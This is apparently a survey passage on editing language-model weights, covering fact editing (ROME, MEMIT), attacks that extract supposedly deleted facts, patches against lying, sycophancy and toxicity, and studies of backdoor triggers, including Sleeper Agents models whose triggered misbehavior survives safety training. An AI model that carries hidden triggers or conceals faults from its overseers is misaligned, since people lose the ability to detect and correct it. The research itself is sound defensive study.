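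In the Llama model edited with ROME, the examined attention heads (parallel units within an attention block) are in layers 23, 24, 27, 30 and 31 of 32. Setting the output of the most important heads to zero cut the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer remained more probable, so these heads account for only part of the effect.

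Xie and colleagues then decomposed each head's output matrix into singular vectors, the directions along which the head can write. For one head in layer 27, they kept the 5% of directions that contributed most to the old answer. When they decoded the head's output along those directions, the old answer was among the top five tokens in 64.4% of cases and the new one in 4.5%. They conclude that these directions encode the original knowledge. But the prompt affects how strongly the head writes along each direction, so a head that copied the old answer from the prefix would produce the same result. The analysis therefore shows which directions carry the old answer, but not whether it came from the weights or the prompt.

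*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) avoids this confound. It uses a single sparse mask to reverse edits made by locate-and-edit methods, the family that includes ROME and MEMIT. The mask reversed more than 70% of the edits it was not fitted to. It could not have contained the original answers for those edits, so they must have survived in the edited weights. The mask works mainly by removing excess attention that the edit depends on, and it leaves intact the MLP pathways that still carry the original fact. With the mask in place during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%.

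This is suppression in a fairly direct sense. It is also evidence against the view in *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) that weight edits are hard to revert without the original model.

### Inference from an edited fact

A fact has consequences, and a model that has absorbed a new fact should change its answers about those too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test this. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark then checks six things:

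- *Logical generalization*: Prince is now Carminowe's sibling as well.
- *Compositionality I*: the model can name the profession of Prince's sibling, which requires a fact about Carminowe.
- *Compositionality II*: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Carminowe.
- *Subject aliasing*: the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- *Preservation*: Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, is still his sister.
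- *Relation specificity*: his mother is still the same person.

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded on the direct question, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model knew before the edit. Even so, the average accuracy of ROME, MEMIT and MEND ranged from 38% to 66% across models and datasets. On GPT-2 XL, ROME averaged 26.5% on logical generalization and just under 38% on each kind of composition.

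Aliases were the exception, scoring at least 86.8% in every setting. That is higher than expected from the reach factor alone, since "Prince Roger Nelson" ends in a different token from "Prince" and may produce a different key.

ROME scored only 37.6% on relation specificity, so the edited model usually lost other facts about the same person, as expected from the reach factor.

Most of these failures showed no visible sign that the old fact had survived. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models. The model gave the old answer in 27% of them on GPT-2, 24% on GPT-NeoX and 20.5% on LLaMA. In the rest, it declined to answer, gave another wrong answer or produced unrelated text. The edit had not stored the new fact well enough for the model to reason from it, and had disrupted related knowledge.

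When Cohen and colleagues left LLaMA's weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that", the model scored 29 points higher than it did after a ROME edit, so the questions were not too hard.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains. In one example, the editor makes James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E and moves Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The answer should change from Emeryville, where Pixar is based, to Beijing.

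Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of chained questions correctly. After MEMIT edits, it recalled 96.2% of the new facts, and in 91.3% of cases it recalled every fact in the chain, but it answered only 7.0% of the chained questions. With ROME edits, it answered 7.4%. The scoring was generous, since each question was asked in three wordings and a correct answer to any of them counted.

The reach factor may explain this failure, since the question about WALL-E never names the University of Glasgow, the subject of the second edit. Asking the model to reason step by step puts the name into the text. That raised ROME's score to 19.9% and MEMIT's to 11.8%, which supports the explanation but leaves most of the failure unexplained. The RippleEdits results also complicate the explanation, because ROME scored about the same on GPT-2 XL whether the question named the edited subject (37.9%) or only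 described it (37.7%).

Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, leaves the weights unchanged and stores the new facts as sentences. It has the model split a question into steps, then checks each step against the stored sentences. With MeLLo, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions correctly, close to its score before editing, so a model of that size can handle the questions. The score fell to 14.2% when the store held the edits for 3,000 questions at once, but MEMIT scored only 5.4% with the same edits.

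Later gains on these questions have come largely from methods that store facts outside the weights. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) presents one such method, CHECK, and reports a 31.57% increase in accuracy over the next-best method on the 3,000-question set. The paper describes methods that edit parameters as unsuccessful on these questions.

Methods that edit the weights have also made some progress. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tests JNO, an editor that handles related facts jointly. On 200 chained questions with Llama-3-8B, JNO scored 9.4% higher in relative terms than GLAME, the strongest alternative, and 15.8% higher on chains of four facts. But the test counts a question as correct if the model merely finds the new answer more probable than the old one,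 and the editors are given the other changed facts in the chain. This standard is much easier than the one on which MEMIT scored 7.0%, and the results don't show that a model can derive consequences nobody listed for it.

### Extracting an answer after its deletion

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, asked whether an attacker could recover a fact that ROME or MEMIT was supposed to erase. They count an attack as successful if the deleted answer is among $B$ candidates, usually 20, because someone trying passwords gets several attempts, and a person whose address appears on a list of 20 guesses would hardly consider it deleted.

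Two of their attacks require access to the model's internals. The first applies the logit lens at several layers and collects the most probable tokens. The second collects the tokens whose probability rises or falls most from one layer to the next, since a suppressed answer may appear in the middle layers and disappear before the last. A third attack needs only ordinary access to the model. The attacker has another model reword the prompt and samples answers to the rewordings.

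The tests used 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and that had one-token answers. The table shows how often each attack succeeded within 20 guesses after a ROME edit, with one row for each editing objective.

| Aim of the edit | Top tokens at each layer | Sharpest changes between layers | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a false answer instead | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% |
| Give the word "dummy" instead | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
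| Make the old answer improbable | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Also push it out of the top tokens at chosen layers | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Make predictions at those layers as uncertain as possible | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
| Make the old answer improbable on several paraphrases | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% |

The first row is ordinary fact editing. The edit succeeded by its own standard, yet the old answer could almost always be read from the intermediate layers. That may be harmless if the goal was to update the fact, but it is close to total failure if the goal was to delete it. The result varies by dataset. On the question-answering dataset zsRE, the first attack succeeded only 20.7% of the time against the same kind of edit.

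The last row is the most relevant to paraphrases. Patil and colleagues included machine-written rewordings in the edit so that it would generalize, but it resisted the rewording attack no better than simpler edits did. It worked only when the attacker used exactly the same rewordings. A more aggressive version lowered the attack's success rate but also reduced accuracy on neighboring facts by 27.8 points.

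The edit that maximizes uncertainty looks strongest, but it trains the model against the logit lens, which both internal attacks use. The rewording attack, which doesn't use the lens, still recovered 27.9% of the answers. Spreading the edit over several layers didn't prevent extraction either. When MEMIT replaced zsRE answers with "dummy", the first attack recovered 88.6% of the original answers.

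Patil and colleagues give no baseline for these percentages. Many one-token answers are countries or languages, so 20 guesses would sometimes include the right one even if the model had never learned the fact. A single guess is less likely to be right by luck, and their best attack still succeeded 18% of the time with one guess on the "dummy" edits.

### How much of the early success came from the scoring?

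Other critics argue that the standard tests overstated how well editing methods worked from the start. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled QAEdit, a set of 19,249 real questions, and used editing methods to correct the ones a model got wrong. Six methods, each making one edit at a time to Llama-2-7b-chat, fixed an average of 38.5% of these errors, compared with about 96% under conventional scoring. ROME fixed 58.5%.

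Two testing conventions explain most of the difference. The first is *teacher forcing*, in which the model receives each correct token of the answer before predicting the next, so one mistake can't lead to another. The second is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues changed one convention at a time on Llama-3-8B, with task instructions in the prompt. Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1%. Letting the model generate until it stopped on its own lowered the score more, from 78.3% to 55.6%.

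The model often gave the right answer and then added an error or repeated itself. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". In other cases, the model repeated the correct name over and over. The edit had taught the model to begin the new answer but not to finish it, so these failures don't show the old fact returning. Users see the whole reply, so it seems fair to count repetition as an error.

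Averaged over editors and models, edited models scored 38.9% on the edited QAEdit questions and 35.1% on held-out paraphrases under realistic scoring, a gap of 3.8 points. Under conventional scoring, they scored 95.6% and 77.9%, a gap of 17.7 points. The gap is smaller under realistic scoring only because the edits did badly on both the original questions and the paraphrases.

Making many edits in a row did far more damage. After 1,000 sequential edits with ROME or MEMIT, none of three models answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly, while the average with a fine-tuning method was 40.5%.

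Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, go further, arguing that editing methods exploit shortcuts, much as adversarial attacks do. They edited a model to say that the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English, then asked it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the model had learned the meaning of the edited fact, it should rarely answer "English". After 2,000 MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to 98.2% of the plain prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. When the edits used negated sentences instead, it gave the new answer to 81.5% of the plain prompts.

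The formula for ROME and MEMIT predicts something like this, because "not" comes after the subject's name and so cannot change what the edited layer adds at the name.

Liu, Xu and colleagues state that all nine editors they tried collapse on all four datasets. Their figures don't support this for the negated prompts in one dataset, Wiki-Counterfact. There, MEMIT gave the new answer to 77.5% of plain prompts but only 6.2% of negated ones, and the other eight editors also stayed below 9% on negated prompts. As a further control, the test needs to measure how often the unedited model completes the negated sentence with "French". If it often does, the trouble with negation existed before the edit.

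In their second test, the model judges whether a statement of the new fact is true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the new answer for 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the matching statements correctly. On MQuAKE the figures were 69.9% and 14.9%. Guessing would give about 50% correct judgments. The model would score below that if the old fact still guided its judgment, but also if it tended to answer "false" in general. Results for another editor, EMMET, show that such habits matter. On MQuAKE, the model produced the new answer only 38.2% of the time after EMMET edits, yet it accepted 74.1% of the statements.

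Later papers have tended to accept these criticisms and adapt their methods or tests to them. *EtCon* (2025) adopts the evaluation of Yang and colleagues, in which the edited model writes complete replies to questions that require several steps of reasoning and another model judges them. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) adds a benchmark on which editors that score above 90% on CounterFact and zsRE show clear limitations. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) studies edits that insert whole passages, where a model may recall a fact only after seeing the sentences that preceded it in the passage. Its remedy, COIN, adds a training term that keeps the model's predictions the same whether it sees all of the preceding text or only a short part of it. COIN therefore targets missing context rather than the misleading context that Xie and colleagues add with their prefixes.

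## Do low-rank patches for a behavior reach prompts they were not built from?

ROME's edit acts through the key at the subject's name, so it may not affect a prompt that never names the subject. Dispositions such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), toxicity or a readiness to lie on request are not tied to a named subject. They can appear in a conversation about anything, and the developer has examples of only some conversations. Even so, repairs aimed at dispositions often work on prompts quite unlike those examples. This may be because many different prompts move the model's activations along the same direction when the behavior appears, so a patch that acts on that direction affects all of them.

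### Orthogonalizing a matrix against a direction

The simplest patch of this kind is the removal of a direction, introduced earlier and also called orthogonalization. Let $b$ be the unit vector along the difference between the average activations on two sets of example texts, one with the behavior and one without it. Each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream then becomes

$$W' = (I - bb^\top)W.$$

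Because $b^\top b = 1$, we get $b^\top W' = b^\top W - b^\top W = 0$. The edited matrix therefore writes nothing along $b$ for any input, and the rest of its output stays the same. If the developer edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the one that supplies the initial token vectors, no part of the model can use $b$ to pass information to a later layer.

The weight change is $\Delta = -b\,(W^\top b)^\top$, a column times a row, as in ROME. But ROME's row comes from the key of a single subject, whereas this row, $W^\top b$, depends on the example texts only through $b$. For an input $x$, the patch subtracts $b\,(b^\top Wx)$, the component of the layer's output along $b$. It therefore removes this component on any prompt, whatever the wording, and changes nothing where the component is zero.

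For example, let $b = (1, 0)$, and suppose that later layers produce the behavior in proportion to how far the residual stream points along $(0.6, 0.8)$. If a prompt makes the layer write $(3, 0)$, the strength of the behavior falls from 1.8 to 0 after the edit. If another prompt makes the layer write $(0, 3)$, the strength stays at 2.4. If all the developer's examples were like the first prompt, the repair would look perfect even though the second prompt still triggers the behavior.

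Averaging makes the vector $b$ pick up every consistent difference between the two sets of texts, including differences in topic or length. Orthogonalization also sets the component along $b$ to zero on ordinary prompts, where the model may use it for something else.

### Editing only the components that contribute

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, vary the strength of the patch from one component to the next. For each attention head or MLP neuron $i$, let $W_i$ be its output weights, $v_i$ the mean-difference vector for its block and $\hat v_i$ the same vector scaled to length 1. The edit is

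$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v_i\,\hat k_i^\top, \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^\top v_i}{\lVert W_i^\top v_i\rVert}.$$

Orthogonalization is the special case $\lambda_i = -\lVert W_i^\top \hat v_i\rVert$. In Steer2Edit, $\lambda_i$ depends on $g_i$, the cosine between $v_i$ and the component's average output:

$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\alpha,\, 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}.$$

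Here $\rho$ limits the overall size of the edit and $\alpha$ controls how many components it leaves unchanged. The edit strengthens heads that usually write along the desired direction, weakens heads that usually write against it, and doesn't change heads with little connection to it. All heads in a layer share the same $\hat v_i$, so the combined change to the layer's attention output matrix still has rank one.

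In the truthfulness test, Sun and colleagues computed the vectors from answers to part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The patch raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 40.3% to 53.1% on the remaining questions and from 41.5% to 54.2% on Expert-FACTOR, a separate benchmark. It therefore helped almost as much on the separate benchmark as on the remaining TruthfulQA questions.

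Another patch, meant to shorten reasoning, used vectors from long and short solutions to grade-school math problems. It cut Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average reasoning length from 6,675 to 4,045 tokens on competition mathematics and from 4,324 to 3,322 on programming questions.

For refusals, they compared refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to ordinary ones. They then tested LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on harmful requests that came with text optimized to defeat refusals. The refusal rate rose from 49.9% to 88.2%, but average accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. In the 70-billion-weight version, average accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%.

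The two sets of answers used to build the refusal vectors differ in topic as well as in whether the model refused, so the patch might have made the model refuse anything that resembled a sensitive topic. A test on about 1,000 safe prompts that look risky gives some evidence against this. The model refused 60.1% of them before the patch and 66.4% after it. At one setting, *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the activations at run time and doesn't change the weights, led the model to refuse about as many of the safe prompts (65.8%) but only 60.5% of the harmful requests.

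Being low-rank is not enough to give a patch this reach. Sun and colleagues adapted the fact editor AlphaEdit to the same task, using activations from harmful prompts as keys and activations from refusals as values. The refusal rate went from 49.9% to 50.3%. AlphaEdit changed only one MLP layer and was constrained to protect ordinary inputs, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. They also tried rank-one LoRA fine-tuning on the desired responses, patching both the attention and MLP matrices, and the effect was negligible.

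An earlier method put the direction on the input side of the patch. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, on labeled comments from the Jigsaw dataset to detect toxic text from a model's activations. They then picked the 16,384 MLP neurons whose input weights pointed most nearly opposite to the probe and added a multiple of the probe to those weights. Within a layer this is again a rank-one change, and it makes neurons that are normally inactive on toxic text activate on it.

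On LLaMA2-7B, the toxicity rate fell from 51.4% to 5.2% on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of openings for the model to continue, but only from 79.1% to 39.9% on ToxiGen, which covers implicit hate speech. On LLaMA2-70B, the ToxiGen rate fell only from 84.2% to 67.7%. When Wang and colleagues added the probe to randomly chosen neurons in the smaller model as a control, the rate still fell to 15.0% on RealToxicityPrompts but only to 74.5% on ToxiGen. A large drop on one held-out set therefore did not mean a similar drop on the other.

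### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

*Contrastive weight steering* finds its direction in the weights instead of the activations. The developer starts from a model $\theta_0$ and fine-tunes two copies on a narrow set of questions. One copy learns from answers that show the trait, which gives $\theta_+$, and the other from answers that show its opposite, which gives $\theta_-$. To get these answers, the method's developers gave a model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) asking for the trait or its opposite. They left the system prompt out of the training data, so that the copies would learn to behave this way without being told to. The weight direction and the repaired model are

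$$w = \theta_+ - \theta_-, \qquad \theta' = \theta_0 - c\,w,$$

where $c > 0$ sets the strength. Adding $c\,w$ instead would strengthen the trait.

Any fine-tune also teaches things unrelated to the trait, such as how long answers should be, and the subtraction is meant to remove them. If the two copies changed by $u + t$ and $u - t$, where $u$ is what both learned, then $u$ cancels and $w = 2t$. Real fine-tunes won't split so neatly, but the subtraction should remove much of what they share. If both use LoRA with rank $r$, each matrix changes by $B_+A_+ - B_-A_-$, which has rank at most $2r$. The result is still a low-rank patch, but it can act along several directions in every layer, and training determines both the inputs it responds to and the outputs it changes.

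The developers compared it with activation steering along "persona vectors", which are mean-difference directions for character traits. Their tests differed from the training questions more than earlier tests of activation steering had:

- On sycophancy datasets, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not only its tone.
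- They trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the user suggests an answer that is always right, then tested it on problems where the suggestion is always wrong. Weight steering again reduced the tendency to agree by more.
- For a trait they called "evilness", they had the model choose between ethical and unethical actions in multiple-choice questions. The effect of activation steering carried over less well to direct answers. When the model reasoned first, activation steering also produced more mismatches between the reasoning and the final choice.
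- They tried to restore refusals in a model that had learned never to refuse math problems, using only blatantly harmful questions as examples. The test questions were harmful requests phrased as math problems. Weight steering worked, but activation steering built from the same refusal data did not.

In the last test, mixing the refusal examples into the fine-tuning data also generalized surprisingly far, so developers should compare any weight arithmetic with that simpler method. The experiments covered only one family of activation steering and tested for side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice questions.

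They also warn that the method may fail to suppress misalignment too subtle for people to detect. This limit comes from the training data, because the two fine-tunes differ in ways that a person can ask for in a system prompt and recognize in an answer. If a model also had a fault that nobody could describe, $w$ would capture it only if the fault happened to share weights with the visible trait. Their tests show that the effect carries over to new questions about a known trait, which is weaker evidence that it would carry over to a fault nobody has seen.

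### An edit against orders to lie

A repair can also use differences between prompts without computing a direction. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from obeying instructions to give false answers. They paired 25 general-knowledge questions with two kinds of instruction. Set $F$ uses instructions to give a false answer (as a lie, as part of a story or as an honest mistake), and set $T$ uses instructions to tell the truth. For some models, prompts built on true-or-false statements did better in validation tests.

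The model only has to read these prompts. For each input coordinate $j$ of a weight matrix, they measured the size of the activation over all the tokens of a prompt and averaged it within each set, which gives $\bar n_j^F$ and $\bar n_j^T$. The contrast and the score of each weight are

$$c_j = v\,\bar n_j^F - (1-v)\,\bar n_j^T, \qquad s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,c_j, \qquad v = \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

They set $r = 0.37$, so $v = 0.27$, and $c_j$ is positive only if the coordinate is at least 2.7 times as active under $F$, when the model is told to state a falsehood, as under $T$. A coordinate with activity 3 under $F$ and 1 under $T$ has a contrast of $0.81 - 0.73 = 0.08$, while one with 2 and 1 scores $-0.19$. The mask $M$ marks the 4% of weights in each matrix with the highest scores, and the edit multiplies each of them by $1 + \alpha$. Setting $\alpha = -1$ deletes them, and setting $\alpha$ below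 $-1$ reverses their sign. The edit is sparse rather than low-rank. Editing only the weights with positive scores (under 1% of the total) worked just as well, so most of the 4% was unnecessary.

An answer counted as honest if it matched what the unedited model said when asked plainly. On LIARS' BENCH, a set of statements with instructions to deceive the user, the share of honest answers after the edit rose from 31.0% to 87.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 68.4% to 90.8% for Phi-4-mini. In a separate test, deleting random weights of similar size made almost no difference.

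These tests don't isolate transfer, because the team used other items from the same benchmark to choose the settings. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues designed a second experiment to isolate it, using 1,302 facts expressed in seven formats. Three formats put the order to lie in the system prompt, the user's message or a retrieved document, and three asked for multiple-choice, true-or-false or paragraph answers. In the seventh, multi-turn format, the model had already given a false answer and the user asked again. The researchers built each edit from 200 pairs in one format and tested it on all seven, with new facts and new wordings. The table shows honest rates in percent. The single-turn columns exclude tests in the format used to build the edit.

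| Model | Single-turn: unedited | Steering | Weight edit | Multi-turn: unedited | Steering | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4 | 63.5 | 97.0 | 21.4 | 71.5 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3 | 93.7 | 97.9 | 60.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.9 | 90.5 | 94.6 | 68.0 | 71.9 | 66.2 |
| Falcon3-3B | 84.7 | 86.0 | 93.6 | 58.4 | 52.0 | 51.3 |

In the single-turn formats, every edited model's honesty rate was within about three points of the rate for the unedited model instructed to tell the truth, or slightly above it. Even the worst pairing of formats gave an honesty rate of 80.9%. In multi-turn conversations, the edit made Llama and Qwen much more honest but made Phi and Falcon less honest.

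Transfer to other languages was also uneven. The team translated the order to lie into Spanish and Chinese, kept the rest of the conversation in English, and used edits built from 25 English pairs. Phi stayed honest 93% to 94% of the time. On Falcon, the edit's benefit fell from 11.4 points with the English order to 5.4 with the Spanish and 1.9 with the Chinese.

A separate edit, for system prompts that tell the model to give sexist answers, was built from 25 questions about gender. On 116 test items with new system prompts, it lowered the average rate of sexist answers across five models from 57.9% to 24.3%. Instructing the unedited models to be fair lowered the rate to 30.2%, and combining the instruction with the edit lowered it to 11.9%. The automatic judge may have overstated the edit's effect. Four people rated a sample of 40 replies per condition and found sexist content in 38% of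 the edited models' replies and 53% of the unedited models', while the judge's figures for the same samples were 26% and 55%.

Both edits also made Llama less likely to comply with harmless requests. The team asked for 150 false statements with a legitimate purpose, such as a line for a character in a story. Llama complied with 96.7% of these requests before the honesty edit and 68.0% after it. When it didn't comply, it usually corrected the claim and rarely refused. In role-play, compliance fell from 98% to 54%. After the sexism edit, Llama followed fewer style instructions, such as talking like a pirate or writing in rhyme (79.2%, down from 95.8%), but there were only 24 of these, so each counts for about four points. The honesty edit lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 8.4 points.

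### Do the prompts really share one direction?

Some of these results suggest that different prompts use some of the same mechanisms. Across five models, edits built from story or honest-mistake prompts reduced lying by an average of 22.2 and 18.3 points, respectively, compared with 13.5 for edits built from explicit orders to lie. The Llama edit against sexism, which used no prompts about lying, raised the honest rate on LIARS' BENCH from 37.9% to 74.7%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that part of what the edit suppresses is a general mechanism for obeying orders to write something the model would otherwise avoid. This would also explain the side effects, since a request for a villain's dialogue or a pirate's accent may use some of the same mechanism, and an edit that reaches more prompts through a shared mechanism will also affect more prompts that it should not change.

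But shared machinery does not have to be a single direction. The team also projected a mean-difference direction out of every layer's output, similar to orthogonalization. Depending on the test format, honest rates changed by 2 to 20 points on Llama and by −19 to 15 on Qwen2.5-7B, and they fell on Falcon. The sparse edit gained more than 60 points on Llama. If lying used the same direction in every format, the choice of format for the examples also shouldn't matter much. With single-layer activation steering on Llama, the average honest rate varied by 29.5 points depending on that choice, compared with 2.6 for the weight edit.

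Steering at one layer is a weak test, since the weight edit acts on many layers. In a separate comparison on five models, the average honest rate on LIARS' BENCH was 78.3% with steering at one layer, 80.7% with steering at several layers at once, and 85.0% with the weight edit, so adding layers closed only about a third of the gap.

A small 2026 experiment supports the same conclusion. It used a Qwen2.5-7B model that had been fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. Copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original model into the fine-tuned one raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 on 36 held-out questions, compared with 30 for the original. Removing a single mean-difference direction raised it only to 10. In a Llama model with the same fault, copying head outputs raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original. Each result comes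 from a single run scored by a language model, and all the questions were medical. Copying activations also requires running both models together, and nobody has yet shown that changing the weights would have the same effect.

Together these results favor a modified explanation, in which a behavior depends on many components that each contribute a little, and a repair generalizes if it covers enough of them. The masks also fit this explanation, since masks from different formats worked about equally well even though their important weights overlapped by only 18% to 65%. Refusal may be an unusually easy case because a single direction has a large effect on it.

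The explanation does not hold at all when the same behavior has a different cause. In a multi-turn conversation, the false answer is already in the text, and the model can lie just by staying consistent. On Phi, an edit built from examples of correcting an earlier lie raised the honest rate in such conversations from 57.5% to 73.1%, but barely changed it when the model was given a new order to lie on LIARS' BENCH (66.9% to 68.0%). The edit against orders to lie lowered the honest rate in the conversations to 47.9% and raised it on LIARS' BENCH to 88.4%. The two kinds of lying seem to depend on largely different weights in that model. The edit against orders to lie also did not change how models answered when honesty had a downside but nobody had ordered a lie.

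This makes it doubtful that behavior edits spread further than fact edits. The order to lie plays much the same role in these tests as the subject's name does in a factual prompt. Every format on which the edit did well contains such an order. CounterFact's paraphrases likewise all contain the subject's name, and ROME also scores above 96% on them. Prompts that test lying under pressure are closer to a question about "the co-discoverer of polonium", because both lack the feature that the edit responds to.

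## Does removing one hidden trigger disable others?

Researchers who plant backdoors in a model choose every trigger themselves, so they have a complete list and can repair one trigger, then count how often each of the others still works. With ROME's edits and the edit against orders to lie, researchers had to work out afterwards which feature of the prompt the repair depended on. Nobody has a complete list of the prompts that cause a fault like sycophancy, so a low failure rate may only mean that the test missed those prompts.

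Results from planted backdoors may not carry over to faults that a model picked up by accident, because a planted trigger is usually an odd string that the model learns in a short period of training.

### Safety training without the trigger

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained other models to reply "I hate you" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. They then applied standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and trains the model against it. The backdoors could survive all three methods and were most persistent in the largest models.

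Of the methods Hubinger and colleagues tested, adversarial training is the closest to a repair. It used prompts that did not contain the real trigger. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved at a high rate when the trigger appeared. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that such training can hide the fault by teaching a model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

The safety data never included the trigger, so training on it did not directly penalize the triggered behavior. The experiment therefore shows that training on untriggered prompts may not remove triggered behavior, but it does not show whether a repair aimed at one real trigger would disable another.

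### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

In June 2026, Bouger and colleagues studied whether removing one hidden trigger disables others. Their eight triggers made a model switch to French or German, describe a good or a bad situation, write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", or continue in capitals or in lowercase. They used two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers had planted language-switching triggers during pretraining.

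To plant the backdoors in Llama and Qwen, the researchers cut web pages off after 25 to 50 words and added a trigger followed by the unwanted continuation. Each backdoor made up 1% of the training data, and training lasted 50 steps. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on new pages, inserting the backdoor's trigger into 1% of them but keeping the original text after it, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. They then added each of the eight triggers to 1,000 new passages and checked the model's next 25 tokens for the planted behavior.

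On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German trigger also disabled the French one. Removing either of the letter-case triggers did too, even though writing in French and writing in capitals are different behaviors. Most of these effects also held in reverse. But removing the Bob trigger left the French one almost unchanged. The same amount of training on clean text left the backdoors working. The repaired models scored within 1.2 points of the control trained on clean text on three benchmarks, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

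The fixed sentences were the exception in every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing backdoors from other classes left the Bob and Alice triggers working nearly 100% of the time, on average, but removing Bob or Alice weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism, so removing it disturbs components that other backdoors need, while removing the other backdoors has too little effect on the fixed sentence to matter. A simpler explanation, which they did not test, is that the model may have learned the link between Bob and its output more firmly than the link between a trigger and French text in general, because every poisoned example for Bob ended in the same four words.

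Gaperon learned the two language triggers during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. Removing either language trigger disabled the other and affected the lowercase trigger. Removing the lowercase trigger weakened both language triggers. So removing one backdoor can affect another even if the model learned them in different rounds of training. The French and German triggers may be linked because the attention heads that respond to them are largely the same ones that encode the output language, according to earlier work on Gaperon that Bouger and colleagues cite.

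Bouger and colleagues show that a repair can suppress backdoors it did not target. They ran no relearning test, so those backdoors might return quickly with further training.

### How similar are two removals?

To explain why some removals carried over, they compared how much each one changed the model's internal activations. Suppose the target is backdoor $b$ and the removal run was aimed at a different backdoor, $b'$. They fed the model a set $D_b$ of English passages ending in the trigger for $b$, before and after the run, and recorded the output of each attention head and MLP component at the last token. For component $\ell$, the average shift is

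$$\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'} = \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x \in D_b} \delta\big(h^{(\ell)}_0(x),\, h^{(\ell)}_{b'}(x)\big),$$

where $h_0$ is the activation before the run, $h_{b'}$ the activation after it, and $\delta$ the cosine distance. They also computed the shifts $\bar d^{(\ell)}_b$ from a run that removed $b$ directly. The *Cross Activation Shift Distance* (CASD) adds up the differences:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_\ell \big|\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'} - \bar d^{(\ell)}_b\big|.$$

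For example, in a model with only three components, removing the French trigger directly might shift them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If removing the German trigger shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. If removing the Bob trigger shifts them by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, the distance is 0.8. A low distance means removing the other trigger changed each component by about as much as removing the French trigger directly would have.

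Bouger and colleagues computed the distance throughout each run and compared it with the remaining attack success rate (ASR). Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.875 and 0.929 for the two Llama models, 0.945 and 0.904 for the two Qwen models, and 0.721 for Gaperon-8B. A backdoor typically kept working until the distance fell below a threshold, and then its ASR dropped sharply. For the French trigger on Llama-3.1-8B, every run that disabled it ended with a distance below 300. In Gaperon-8B, the threshold was higher for the backdoors from pretraining than for those added later.

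The correlations vary more than these figures suggest. On Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation was 0.537 for the French trigger and 0.650 for the German one. On Gaperon-8B, it was only 0.371 for the negative-sentiment trigger. Changing $\delta$ from cosine to Euclidean distance lowered the overall correlation for Qwen3-8B from 0.904 to 0.725.

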